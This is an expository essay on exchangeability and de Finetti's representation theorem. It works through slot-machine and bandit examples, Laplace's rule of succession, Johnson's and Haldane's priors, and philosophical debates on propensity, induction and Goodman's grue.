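# Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem in learning from actions and rewards

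## Beliefs about sequences of choices and rewards

De Finetti's theorem is, roughly, the result in probability theory that anyone who regards the order of an endless sequence of observations as irrelevant must reason as if each observation were an independent draw from one fixed but unknown distribution. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published it in the 1930s as part of a larger programme that treated every probability as somebody's degree of belief. Statisticians use the theorem to explain what an "unknown quantity", such as the bias of a coin, means.

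How a coin lands does not depend on who is watching, but many learners' choices affect what they observe, as when a gambler picks a slot machine, a doctor picks a drug, or a website picks a headline. It is much less obvious that de Finetti's reasoning applies to these observations than to coin tosses. Stating the question precisely requires a little probability theory, most of which can be introduced with two plays of one slot machine.

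### Two plays of one machine

Suppose a machine pays either 1 or 0 on each play. Two plays have four possible results: 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the left digit is the payout of the first play. A gambler's joint distribution over the two plays gives each result a probability, and the four probabilities add up to 1. De Finetti favoured interpreting these probabilities as betting prices. A gambler who gives a result the probability 3/4 will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that result occurs.

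The joint distribution also settles how the gambler's expectations change with experience. After a win on the first play, only 11 and 10 remain possible. The gambler drops the other two results and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1 again, which makes the probability of a second win

$$P(\text{second win} \mid \text{first win}) = \frac{P(11)}{P(11)+P(10)}.$$

The left-hand side is a conditional probability, and the dropping and rescaling is called conditioning. Bayesian updating is the policy of adopting the conditional probability as one's new probability once the first result is known. The conditional probability of the next observation, given those already seen, is called a predictive probability.

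Here are three joint distributions that a gambler might have:

| Result | The machine pays half the time, for certain | A win makes another win likelier | The machine pays early to draw players in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A gambler who is certain that the machine pays half the time treats the plays as independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short: each play has the same distribution, and no play carries information about another. The probability of any string of results is then a product, with one factor for each play. Write $p$ for the known payout rate, and suppose that nine plays have produced $k$ wins. The predictive probability for the tenth play is

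$$\frac{p^k(1-p)^{9-k}\cdot p}{p^k(1-p)^{9-k}} = p.$$

The terms for past outcomes cancel, so this gambler assigns probability 1/2 to a win on the tenth play whether the first nine plays were all wins or all losses. That is reasonable if the gambler has read the machine's program. But a gambler with this belief takes the machine's odds as already known, and no amount of playing will change the belief.

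A gambler who is unsure how often a slot machine pays out should not treat its plays as independent. A win is evidence that the machine pays out often, so it should raise the gambler's probability of winning the next play, even though it has no effect on the machine. People often say that the plays are independent, and this may well be right as a description of the machine, which keeps no memory of earlier plays.

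That is what happens under the probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3. The gambler's initial probability of winning the first play is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The probability of winning the second play is then 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, after a win, and 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, after a loss.

A belief like this can come from doubt between several payout rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* gives the example of a student tasting cups of tea, who is either guessing and right half the time, or has some skill and is right three times in four. Suppose an observer gives guessing a probability of 2/3 and skill 1/3. The observer's probability that the student will get the first cup right is then 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 7/12, or about 0.58. The student then gets five cups right in a row, which had a probability of 1/32 under guessing and 243/1024 under skill. Using Bayes'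 theorem, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of this result under that hypothesis, then rescales. The odds on skill go from 2 to 1 against to nearly 4 to 1 in favour, and the predictive probability for the sixth cup rises to about 0.70. Under either hypothesis alone, the answers are i.i.d. and past answers don't help predict the next one, so the observer learns from them only because of the doubt about which hypothesis is true.

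### Exchangeable beliefs

In the tea example, the observer first wrote down the possible rates and then derived a joint distribution from them. De Finetti started with the joint distribution and looked for a property of it that would justify talking about rates.

The feature is exchangeability. A sequence $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is exchangeable when reordering finitely many of its positions leaves its joint probability unchanged, that is, when

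$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=P(X_{\pi(1)}=x_1,\dots,X_{\pi(n)}=x_n)$$

for every length $n$ and every reordering $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $n$. With only two plays, this comes down to giving 10 and 01 the same probability. A gambler who thinks that the machine pays early to draw players in fails the test, with 1/2 against 1/6. The other two gamblers in the table pass.

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, since multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same product. The converse is false. Suppose a gambler assigns probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 to win-win, win-loss, loss-win and loss-loss. These beliefs are exchangeable, and the plays are identically distributed because each has a 1/2 probability of winning. But if the plays were also independent, two wins would have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, not 1/3. Exchangeability is therefore weaker than i.i.d., and it allows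 the dependence between plays that a gambler needs to learn from past results.

Two plays are too few to tell whether a longer sequence is exchangeable. Suppose a gambler who believes in streaks thinks the first play is a toss-up and each later play repeats the previous result with probability 2/3. The two-play probabilities are again 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. For three plays, this gambler gives 110 a probability of 1/9 but 101 only 1/18, because the result changes once in 110 and twice in 101. Both strings contain two wins, so the belief is not exchangeable. An exchangeable belief can have the same two-play probabilities, for instance one that gives 1/4 each to 111 and 000 and 1/12 to each of the other six strings. After a win followed by a loss, the streak believer puts the chance of a win on the next play at 1/3, while a gambler with this exchangeable belief puts it at 1/2, having seen one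 win and one loss.

Exchangeability greatly reduces the number of probabilities a learner has to choose. The British philosopher W. E. Johnson studied the condition in 1924 as the "permutation postulate", and Rudolf Carnap later made it a requirement of his theory of inductive reasoning. In Carnap's way of counting, the sixteen possible results of four plays fall into five groups according to the number of wins, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members. Exchangeability requires all the results in a group to have the same probability. For ten plays there are 1,024 results but only eleven groups. A learner with an exchangeable belief can therefore ignore the order of past results and predict from the number of plays and the number of wins.

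None of this shows that anyone should have exchangeable beliefs. *From exchangeability to rational belief* (2025) treats exchangeability as a sensible default for someone with no reason to think order is informative, and names time order, causal dependence and context as things that often break it. Carnap also thought it implausible to require exchangeability for objects already known to differ. A gambler who sees a technician open the machine after the fifth play has good reason to treat the sixth differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more sceptical. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, he doubts that rational degrees of belief should have the symmetry that de Finetti's account seems to rely on, even for a world that consists of nothing but an endless series of coin flips.

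This complaint seems fair against anyone who thinks rational beliefs must be exchangeable, since the streak believer's probabilities obey all the axioms. But it doesn't affect the theorem, which constrains how people reason only if their beliefs are exchangeable.

### Choosing which reward to see

So far the gambler has had only one machine. With several, the gambler faces a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the reward of the chosen action. The name comes from slot machines, called "one-armed bandits", which took a player's money at the pull of a lever (*Bandits roaming Hilbert space*, 2025). Each action is therefore called an arm, even when it is a drug or a headline. The reward is the number the learner receives for the action, where higher is better.

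The history is the list of actions taken and rewards received so far. Someone who has won on machine A, lost on A and then won on B has the history (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 1). A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. "Always play A" is a policy, and so is "stay after a win, switch after a loss". *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) also requires that, given the history, the choice of action be independent of all the rewards, including future ones. For example, a learner may toss a coin to decide but may not use a tip from the machine's owner about future rewards.

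In the basic version of the problem in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), each reward is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the chosen arm and is unknown to the learner. This is a good starting point for designing algorithms, but it assumes the answer to de Finetti's question because it posits the unknown distribution from the outset.

Rewards are unusual observations because the learner chooses which one to see and never sees the others. Some repeated choices reveal more, and Slivkins compares three cases. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. A shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price, but learns nothing about higher prices. A news website that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicks on it, but not whether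 the reader would have clicked on a different one.

The rewards can be pictured as a table, filled in before play begins, with a row for each play and a column for each machine. Each cell shows what that machine would pay on that play. The learner sees only one cell in each row, so some beliefs about the table can't be tested. For example, one gambler might think machines A and B always pay on the same plays, each with probability 1/2, while another thinks exactly one of them pays on each play, with equal chances for A and B. Both think the plays are independent of each other. These beliefs contradict each other, and seeing both cells in a single row would refute one of them. But because the gamblers see only one cell per row, both expect a sequence of fair coin tosses whatever policy they follow, and the rewards they receive can never favor one belief over the other. *Statistical Equilibrium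 of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) proves more generally that if two distributions are the same for each machine taken separately, no policy can tell them apart, even one that adapts to what it has seen.

The learner's choices also affect the order of the rewards. Suppose that machine A always pays and machine B never does, and that the learner plays A and then B. The rewards must then be 1, 0 and cannot be 0, 1, so the reward sequence on its own is not exchangeable. Each machine always gives the same reward, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the learner's plan. A symmetry condition for rewards therefore has to take the actions into account.

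### What an unknown payout rate could be

An unknown payout rate is hard to make sense of if probabilities are degrees of belief. The American statistician Leonard Savage pointed this out in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. 園 (2001) discusses the passage in *コインの投げ上げに関する未知固定の確率について*, a paper on "unknown but fixed" probabilities in coin tossing. Someone who thinks that a coin's probability of landing heads is a property of the coin can sensibly estimate it by tossing the coin. But on the personal view of probability, strictly interpreted, "no probability is unknown" to the person whose probability it is. A payout rate that a gambler doesn't know therefore can't be the gambler's own degree of belief, and a subjectivist has to explain what else the rate is.

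De Finetti's theorem shows that an exchangeable belief about a single infinite sequence can always be written as an average over i.i.d. beliefs with different rates. A gambler with such a belief can therefore speak of an unknown rate without believing in anything beyond the plays themselves. When rewards depend on actions, it is an open question which judgements of symmetry entitle a learner to speak of a machine's unknown payout rate. Much practical work depends on the answer. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes exchangeability over time as an assumption "inherent to most studies" of bandit problems.

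Eight decision problems illustrate the question. The first is a single slot machine played forever, the case de Finetti's theorem was designed for. The second is a prize draw from a box with a fixed number of tickets, which is just as symmetric but finite. The third has two slot machines, played one at a time. A natural candidate here is symmetry within each machine's own results, a form of what de Finetti in 1938 called partial exchangeability, as *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) recounts. In the fourth, a gambler chooses the next machine based on past rewards, so luck affects which machine gets played. In the fifth, a researcher learns from the records of a doctor, who may have made choices for reasons the records omit. The sixth involves machines that change over time. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one arm pays steadily at a rate of 0.8 while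 the other's rate jumps at random between 0 and 1. The seventh is a game in which opponents respond to earlier moves. Simon Huttegger's *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* shows that learning rules that ignore order fail on patterns as simple as taking turns. The eighth is a news recommender that predicts readers' clicks directly from past clicks, without a parameter for each article's popularity.

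## One slot machine played repeatedly: de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a gambler will play one slot machine forever. Each play pays 1 or 0, and the gambler thinks the order of the results is irrelevant. By de Finetti's theorem, there is then exactly one probability distribution $Q$ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that the gambler's probability for any particular string of $n$ results with $k$ wins is

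$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dQ(\theta).$$

The expression $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ is the probability that a gambler who is certain that the payout rate is $\theta$ would assign to the string. The integral averages this probability over all possible rates, weighted by $Q$. An exchangeable belief about an endless sequence is therefore a mixture of i.i.d. models. Statisticians call $\theta$ a latent parameter and $Q$ the mixing measure. $Q$ serves as a Bayesian prior, the distribution over $\theta$ before any data come in.

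The observer of the tea-tasting student started from rates, with a mixing measure that put weight 2/3 on the rate 1/2 and weight 1/3 on the rate 3/4. Someone who has never thought about rates, and has only betting prices for strings of results, also has a mixing measure if those prices are exchangeable.

De Finetti worked out exchangeability between 1928 and 1930, according to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*. Regazzini and Bassetti's *The unsung de Finetti's first paper about exchangeability* (2008) points out that his first essay on the subject already contained all the main results for sequences of events. That essay never became as well known as his later papers, such as *La prévision* (1937), which connected exchangeability to the view of probability as degree of belief.

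### A proof with an urn

Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* contains a short proof that treats the first few plays as draws from an urn.

Take the first $n$ plays and a much larger number $N$. Imagine that someone tells the gambler that exactly $M$ of the first $N$ plays will win, without saying which. Because the gambler's belief is exchangeable, every way of placing $M$ wins among $N$ plays is equally probable. The first $n$ plays are then just like $n$ draws from an urn with $M$ winning tickets and $N-M$ losing ones, where nobody puts a ticket back. With 6 winning tickets out of 10, the probability of a win followed by a loss is 6/10 × 4/9, or about 0.267. In general, a given string with $k$ wins has the probability

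$$\frac{M(M-1)\cdots(M-k+1)\;\times\;(N-M)(N-M-1)\cdots(N-M-(n-k)+1)}{N(N-1)\cdots(N-n+1)}.$$

The gambler doesn't know $M$ but does have a probability for each possible value of $M$, since these are probabilities about the first $N$ plays. Averaging the urn formula with these probabilities as weights gives exactly the gambler's probability for the string, for every $N \ge n$.

Taking a few tickets out of a huge urn barely changes the share of winning tickets left. With 600 winning tickets out of 1,000, a win followed by a loss has probability 0.2402, compared with 0.24 if the first ticket were put back. If $\theta = M/N$ is the share of winning tickets at the start, the urn formula is approximately $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ when $N$ is large. As $N$ grows with $n$ fixed, the largest error over all values of $\theta$ shrinks to zero.

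The weights also change with $N$, forming a distribution $Q_N$ over the share of wins in the first $N$ plays. By Helly's theorem, some subsequence of these distributions converges to a limit $Q$. The gambler's probability for the first $n$ results doesn't depend on $N$, so it equals the limit of the averages, which is the integral in the theorem.

There can be only one such $Q$. For $n$ straight wins, the integral is the average of $\theta^n$, so the gambler's probabilities for one win, two straight wins and so on fix the averages of $\theta$, $\theta^2$ and every higher power. These averages completely determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

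The proof needs an infinite sequence because $N$ must grow without limit. A belief about a fixed number of plays can be exchangeable and still have no such representation, as with tickets drawn from a box without replacement.

### The parameter as a long-run frequency

The parameter also has a meaning in terms of the plays, which follows from exchangeability and some algebra. Write $f_n$ for the share of wins in the first $n$ plays, $p_1$ for the gambler's probability of winning any one play, and $p_2$ for the probability of winning any two. For $m$ greater than $n$, multiplying out the squares gives

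$$E\big[(f_n-f_m)^2\big]=(p_1-p_2)\left(\frac1n-\frac1m\right).$$

The gambler in the earlier table who gave two wins a probability of 1/3 has $p_1=1/2$ and $p_2=1/3$. If this gambler's belief about the infinite sequence of plays is exchangeable, the expected squared gap between the share of wins after 100 plays and the share at any later point is less than 1/600. The typical gap is therefore at most about 0.04, and after 10,000 plays it is at most about 0.004.

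So the gambler expects the share of wins to stabilize. A stronger argument shows that it converges with probability one. Since $Q_N$ is the distribution of the share of wins in $N$ plays, the limiting share has the distribution $Q$. The latent parameter $\theta$ is the long-run frequency of wins.

De Finetti's theorem addresses Savage's complaint that nobody can have an unknown personal probability. The unknown payout rate is a property of an endless record of plays, and the gambler has seen only the beginning of that record.

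The "probability one" here is the gambler's own probability. Poirier (2010) stresses in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that the theorem commits people to believing in a limiting frequency, but the physical world need not have one. Exchangeability also isn't the only belief that leads people to expect a limit. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note that it is enough for the probabilities to stay the same when the whole sequence shifts along by one play. The gambler who believes in streaks meets this condition, and is sure that half of all plays will win in the long run. But the last result still helps this gambler predict the next one, so the plays aren't independent even when the long-run frequency is known. With an exchangeable belief, anyone who knew that frequency could ignore everything else about past results.

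### The rule of succession

Dividing the probability of a record that ends in one more win by the probability of the record so far gives the predictive probability:

$$P(\text{win next}\mid k\text{ wins in }n)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dQ(\theta)}{\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dQ(\theta)}.$$

This is the average of $\theta$ after a Bayesian update on the record. Statisticians call the updated distribution over rates the posterior.

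The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the best-known case in 1774. He used a uniform prior, which spreads its weight evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The integral of $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ is then $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and most of the factors cancel in the ratio:

$$\frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!}{(n+2)!}\cdot\frac{(n+1)!}{k!\,(n-k)!}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the rule of succession. After 7 wins in 10 plays, the probability of winning the next is 8/12, or 2/3. Before any plays it is 1/2. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, which matter less as the number of real plays grows.

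The uniform prior reproduces numbers from the earlier examples. The average of $\theta^2$ is 1/3 and the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 1/6, so a gambler with this prior gives probability 1/3 to each of 11 and 00, and 1/6 to each of 10 and 01. The same prior produces the exchangeable belief about three plays that gave 1/4 to 111 and 1/12 to 110.

A gambler can also state the uniform prior without mentioning rates. Poirier reports that Thomas Bayes argued for treating every possible number of wins in $n$ plays as equally probable, so that each number from 0 to $n$ has probability $1/(n+1)$. A gambler who believes this for every $n$ must have a uniform mixing measure $Q$, because the probabilities of straight wins determine $Q$.

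Other gamblers with exchangeable beliefs, who also treat the order of wins and losses as irrelevant, can draw different conclusions from the same 7 wins in 10. Someone certain that the machine pays half the time still gives the next play a 1/2 chance of winning. Someone with the tea observer's prior gives it about 0.63, because they now consider the rates 1/2 and 3/4 about equally likely.

### Rewards of any size

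Many machines have payouts other than 0 and 1. If the possible payouts are 0, 1 and 5, the parameter is a list of three rates, one for each payout, that add up to 1. If a payout can be any amount of money, the parameter has to be a probability distribution over amounts.

Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, proved the theorem for a very wide class of observations. For numerical rewards, any infinite exchangeable belief has the form

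$$P(X_1\in A_1,\dots,X_n\in A_n)=\int F(A_1)\cdots F(A_n)\,dQ(F),$$

where each $A_i$ is a set of possible rewards, such as "more than 10 dollars", and $F(A_i)$ is the probability that the distribution $F$ gives to it. The integral now runs over all distributions. It is as if chance first picked an $F$ using the weights in $Q$ and then drew every reward from it independently.

Here too the parameter corresponds to something in the record, the limit of the empirical distribution. After $n$ plays, the empirical distribution gives each observed reward a weight of $1/n$. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, review the proof that it converges with probability one and that its limit has the distribution $Q$. The predictive distribution for the next reward converges to the same limit, so after enough plays the gambler expects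 to give rewards probabilities close to the proportions in which they have come up.

Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed in 1979 that de Finetti's theorem can fail when the space of possible observations has no structure beyond what is needed to define probabilities. The theorem still holds when rewards are ordinary numbers.

### From exchangeability to a family of distributions

Exchangeability determines more when the only rewards are wins and losses. A single number determines a distribution over 0 and 1, so everyone with an exchangeable belief agrees on the formula $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ and can disagree only about $Q$. When rewards can be any size, people with exchangeable beliefs agree that there is some unknown distribution $F$, but not necessarily that it is normal or belongs to any other named family. Poirier doubts that the general theorem is very useful in practice by itself,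 because few people can say how they would spread their belief over every possible distribution.

Statisticians usually fill the gap by assuming a family, but they can also derive one from further judgements about the rewards. For example, suppose a machine pays whole numbers of dollars, and a gambler knows that two plays paid 2 dollars in total. Exchangeability makes "2 then 0" as probable as "0 then 2", but it doesn't settle how probable "1 then 1" is relative to them. A gambler might think each dollar is equally likely to have come from either play, which gives "1 then 1" a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Another gambler might give each of the three results a probability of 1/3. If both gamblers reason this way for every total and every number of plays, the first gambler's rewards must be a mixture of i.i.d. Poisson rewards, the distribution that statisticians often use for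 counts of rare events. The second gambler's must be a mixture of i.i.d. geometric rewards, where each extra dollar lowers the probability by the same factor.

Poirier collects several results of this kind. In each, the gambler knows some summary of the rewards and regards every sequence of rewards compatible with it as equally probable. For wins and losses, the summary is the number of wins, and this judgement is exchangeability.

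| What the gambler knows about $N$ rewards | What the gambler treats as equally probable | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Total of whole-number rewards | Every way of assigning each dollar to a play | Poisson |
| Total of whole-number rewards | Every list of rewards with that total | Geometric |
| Total of rewards of any positive size | Every list with that total | Exponential |
| Largest reward | Every list of rewards between 0 and that value | Uniform from 0 to an unknown maximum |
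| Sum of the squared rewards | Every list with that sum of squares | Normal with mean 0 |
| Average reward, and sum of squared distances from it | Every list that matches both | Normal with unknown mean and spread |

The judgement has to hold for every $N$, and the sequence has to be infinite. For the normal distribution with mean 0, the judgement is symmetry under rotation. Suppose a machine can pay out or charge any amount. A gambler with exchangeable beliefs thinks rewards of 3 and then 4 are as probable as 4 and then 3. With rotational symmetry, the gambler also thinks they are as probable as 5 and then 0, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2 + 0^2$. (For continuous rewards, "as probable" means having the same probability density.) This is a strong opinion. Many people who are willing to ignore order would reject it, and anyone who thinks that a machine usually pays small amounts and occasionally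 a jackpot should reject it.

Fortini and Petrone describe another approach, which starts from predictions. A gambler may think that some summary of past rewards, such as their average, contains all the information needed to predict the next one. If the predictions also change smoothly with the summary, the unknown distribution must belong to a family whose parameter is the long-run value of that summary. For example, after $n$ rewards, a gambler might predict the next one with a normal distribution centred on $n/(n+1)$ times the average so far, with variance $(n+2)/(n+1)$. Bayesian updating gives the same prediction when rewards are normal with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

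### From exchangeability to a prior

Even with a family specified, the gambler still needs a prior. The best-known way to derive one from judgements about results comes from W. E. Johnson, who also proposed the permutation postulate. Suppose a machine has at least three possible payouts, and every finite string of payouts has positive probability. Johnson also assumed that the predictive probability of a payout depends only on how often it has come up and on the total number of plays. If a machine can pay 0, 1 or 5, and has paid 5 once in ten plays, the probability that the next play pays 5 doesn't depend on how the other nine plays divided between 0 and 1. I. J. Good named this the "sufficientness" postulate, having first called it "sufficiency", which already had another meaning in statistics.

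The assumption looks modest, but together with exchangeability it almost fixes the predictions. Unless the gambler treats the plays as independent, and so learns nothing, there must be positive constants $a_1,\dots,a_t$, one for each of the $t$ payouts, such that

$$P(\text{payout } j \text{ next}\mid n_1,\dots,n_t)=\frac{n_j+a_j}{n+a_1+\dots+a_t}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of times payout $j$ has come up in $n$ plays. The mixing measure is then a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the uniform prior to several payouts. With all constants equal to 1, the gambler in the example assigns probability 2/13 to another 5. Johnson had a stroke in 1927 before he could publish the result, and it appeared in 1932, after his death. Carnap later independently reached much the same formula.

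With only two payouts, the postulate adds nothing to exchangeability, because the numbers of wins and plays already determine the number of losses. Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker found a substitute in 1979. They showed that if the gambler learns from experience and the predictive probability of a win is always a linear function of the share of wins so far, the prior must be a beta distribution. The rule of succession then becomes $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$ for some positive $a$ and $b$.

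A Pólya urn leads to the same predictions. The urn starts with one winning and one losing ticket, and each drawn ticket goes back with another of the same kind. After $k$ wins in $n$ draws, the urn holds $k+1$ winning tickets out of $n+2$, so the probability that the next draw wins is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, as in Laplace's rule. Other starting numbers of tickets correspond to other values of $a$ and $b$.

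None of this determines the constants, which can matter a great deal early on. Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan suggested working them out by asking people which number of wins is most probable in a run of plays, and how much less probable the neighbouring numbers are.

Exchangeability does rule out setting $a$ and $b$ to zero. That choice would make the predictive probability equal the observed frequency, so 7 wins in 10 would give 0.7. But the weights in $Q$ would then add up to infinity, and an exchangeable belief needs a mixing measure whose weights add up to 1. The rule would also make a gambler who won the first play certain of winning every later one.

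Johnson's postulate isn't always reasonable either. If a machine can pay any whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, a payout of 49 should probably make 50 look more likely, but the postulate rules this out. Fortini and Petrone think it makes sense only when the possible results are categories, with no two closer to each other than to the rest.

### Propensity or by-product of belief

De Finetti's slogan was "Probability does not exist". He meant that probabilities describe people's expectations, not properties of coins or machines. On this reading, the theorem explains why it is useful to talk about unknown payout rates even though machines have no such rates. The gambler starts with beliefs about plays, and the rate is derived from them. Poirier, who shares this outlook, calls parameters "mathematical fictions" that help people think and communicate. Two gamblers with exchangeable beliefs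 can discuss "the rate" and disagree only about the prior.

The rival view is that a slot machine has a propensity to pay, a physical disposition that comes from its reels or its program. $Q$ then describes the gambler's uncertainty about how strong this propensity is. Wagenmakers and colleagues note that people commonly see $\theta$ as physical in this way, but that the formula doesn't determine whether it is.

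An exchangeable belief can't by itself show that there is a stable propensity behind the results. Suppose somebody fills an urn with a share of winning tickets picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each ticket just goes back after the draw. This urn has a fixed chance of winning, which the gambler doesn't know, whereas the Pólya urn has none because its contents change after every draw. Yet every string of results has the same probability for both urns, so the theorem gives the same $\theta$ and the same $Q$ for both. A gambler who watches only the results can never tell which urn it is.

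The propensity view still has some points in its favour. A machine that its owner scraps after ten plays seems to have had a payout rate, although it has no long-run frequency. The propensity also seems to explain why exchangeability is a sensible opinion. The natural reason to treat plays differently after a technician has opened the machine is that the technician may have changed how it works. A follower of de Finetti can answer that the gambler simply believes that plays after a repair may go differently, and that endless sequences are a convenient idealisation. This answer accounts for the gambler's reasoning, but it doesn't explain why actual machines so often produce stable frequencies, since a belief about a machine doesn't cause its frequencies.

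The theorem seems to support de Finetti on the narrower point that nobody needs propensities to predict. Fortini and Petrone describe uncertainty about the parameter as uncertainty about observations that haven't arrived yet. Someone who had seen the whole endless record would have no uncertainty left. A gambler can also write down predictive probabilities directly, without using the parameter. But someone who believes in propensities can accept all of this, because propensities could exist even if prediction doesn't require them.

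### Hume's problem of induction

The philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. We can't answer that it has done so until now, because using the past as evidence about the future already assumes that the two are alike. Poirier, and separately Wagenmakers and colleagues, present de Finetti's theorem as a solution. If a gambler has an exchangeable belief, and its mixing measure gives some weight to every range of rates, the gambler's predictions will be close to the past frequencies after enough plays. A gambler with this belief who predicted otherwise would have probabilities that contradict each other.

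The obvious objection is that exchangeability is already an assumption about the future, since a gambler who treats the next thousand plays as interchangeable with the last thousand has assumed that the past is a fair guide. The assumption is stronger than it looks for endless sequences, where a win can never make the next win less probable. This is because the probability of two wins is the average of $\theta^2$, which is never smaller than the square of the average of $\theta$. The same holds after any record of plays. Someone who thinks that a loss is "due" after a win therefore can't have an exchangeable belief about an endless sequence, even if their probabilities are coherent.

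Exchangeability is also not enough for learning. Suppose a sceptic gives every string of $n$ results the same probability, $1/2^n$. This is the exchangeable belief of the gambler who is certain that the machine pays half the time, and no record of wins will change it. The sceptic breaks no rule of probability, but cannot learn because the mixing measure puts all its weight on one rate.

De Finetti's side can reply that no theory could meet Hume's demand for a justification that assumes nothing. The theorem instead provides a link between opinions. People who think that order is irrelevant, and who haven't made up their minds about the frequency, are committed to learning from experience whether they know it or not. That seems right, and it is more than Hume offered. But the conclusion depends on already holding those opinions, and Poirier himself says there is no guarantee that the resulting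 predictions will be good, which was a large part of what worried Hume.

**Goodman's "grue".** The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different difficulty in the mid-twentieth century. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later.

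Two gamblers can both have exchangeable beliefs about a slot machine and still make opposite predictions from the same plays, because their beliefs are exchangeable under different descriptions of the plays. Suppose a play is a win if it pays 1, and a flip-win if it is one of the first ten and pays 1 or comes later and pays 0. If the first ten plays all pay 1, they are all both wins and flip-wins. A gambler with a uniform prior over the frequency of wins then gives a win on the eleventh play a probability of 11/12. A gambler with a uniform prior over the frequency of flip-wins gives a flip-win that same probability, and so expects the eleventh play to pay 0.

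A learner cannot avoid this by treating both wins and flip-wins as exchangeable. If wins are exchangeable, plays 10 and 11 have the same probability $p$ of winning. If flip-wins are exchangeable too, a win on play 10 is as probable as a loss on play 11, so $p$ is 1/2. Comparing plays 9 and 10 with plays 10 and 11 in the same way shows that two wins are as probable as a win followed by a loss, so each has probability 1/4. The average of $\theta^2$ then equals the square of the average of $\theta$, which happens only when $\theta$ is certain to be 1/2. So only the sceptic, who learns nothing, can treat both as exchangeable.

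Goodman replied that some words, such as "green", are "entrenched" because people have often used them in successful predictions, while "grue" has never been used that way. This describes what people do quite well, though Hume could ask why past success with a word should count. A subjectivist can accept that choosing a description is part of having an opinion, and that logic doesn't determine the choice. The gambler can also hedge. Someone who gives 99 percent of the weight to exchangeable wins and 1 percent to exchangeable flip-wins will put the chance of winning the eleventh play, after ten wins, at about 0.91. If that play wins as well, the odds against flip-wins rise from 99:1 to 1,089:1. But the first ten plays did not change the odds, and the switch could instead happen at any of infinitely many later plays, so the gambler has to supply the weights.

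**Universal laws.** After $n$ straight wins, the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ that the next $m$ plays are all wins. This falls to zero as $m$ grows, so the hypothesis that the machine always pays has probability zero before the first play, and no number of wins can change that. Many people find this absurd. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, gave an example in which, after 100 confirming cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing. Mathematicians have checked the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for all even numbers up to $4\times10^{18}$. Laplace's rule would still give probability zero to the conjecture holding without exception. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wrote that this kind of result "does not correspond to my state of belief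 or anybody else's".

The trouble comes from the prior. Any mixing measure that gives no weight to the exact rate $\theta=1$ has the same consequence, and this includes every continuous one. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half of the weight on $\theta=1$ and spreading the other half evenly over all rates. After $n$ straight wins, the probability that the machine always pays is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the number that Laplace gave to a single further win. The probability of winning the next play becomes

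$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n+2}=1-\frac{1}{(n+2)^2}.$$

After ten wins, the probability that the next play wins is 143/144 under Haldane's prior and 11/12 under Laplace's rule. The probability that the next eleven plays all win is 23/24 under Haldane's prior and 1/2 under Laplace's rule. A single loss rules out the universal law, and from then on the gambler predicts as Laplace would. Both priors make the plays exchangeable, so the objection applies to the uniform prior and not to de Finetti's theorem.

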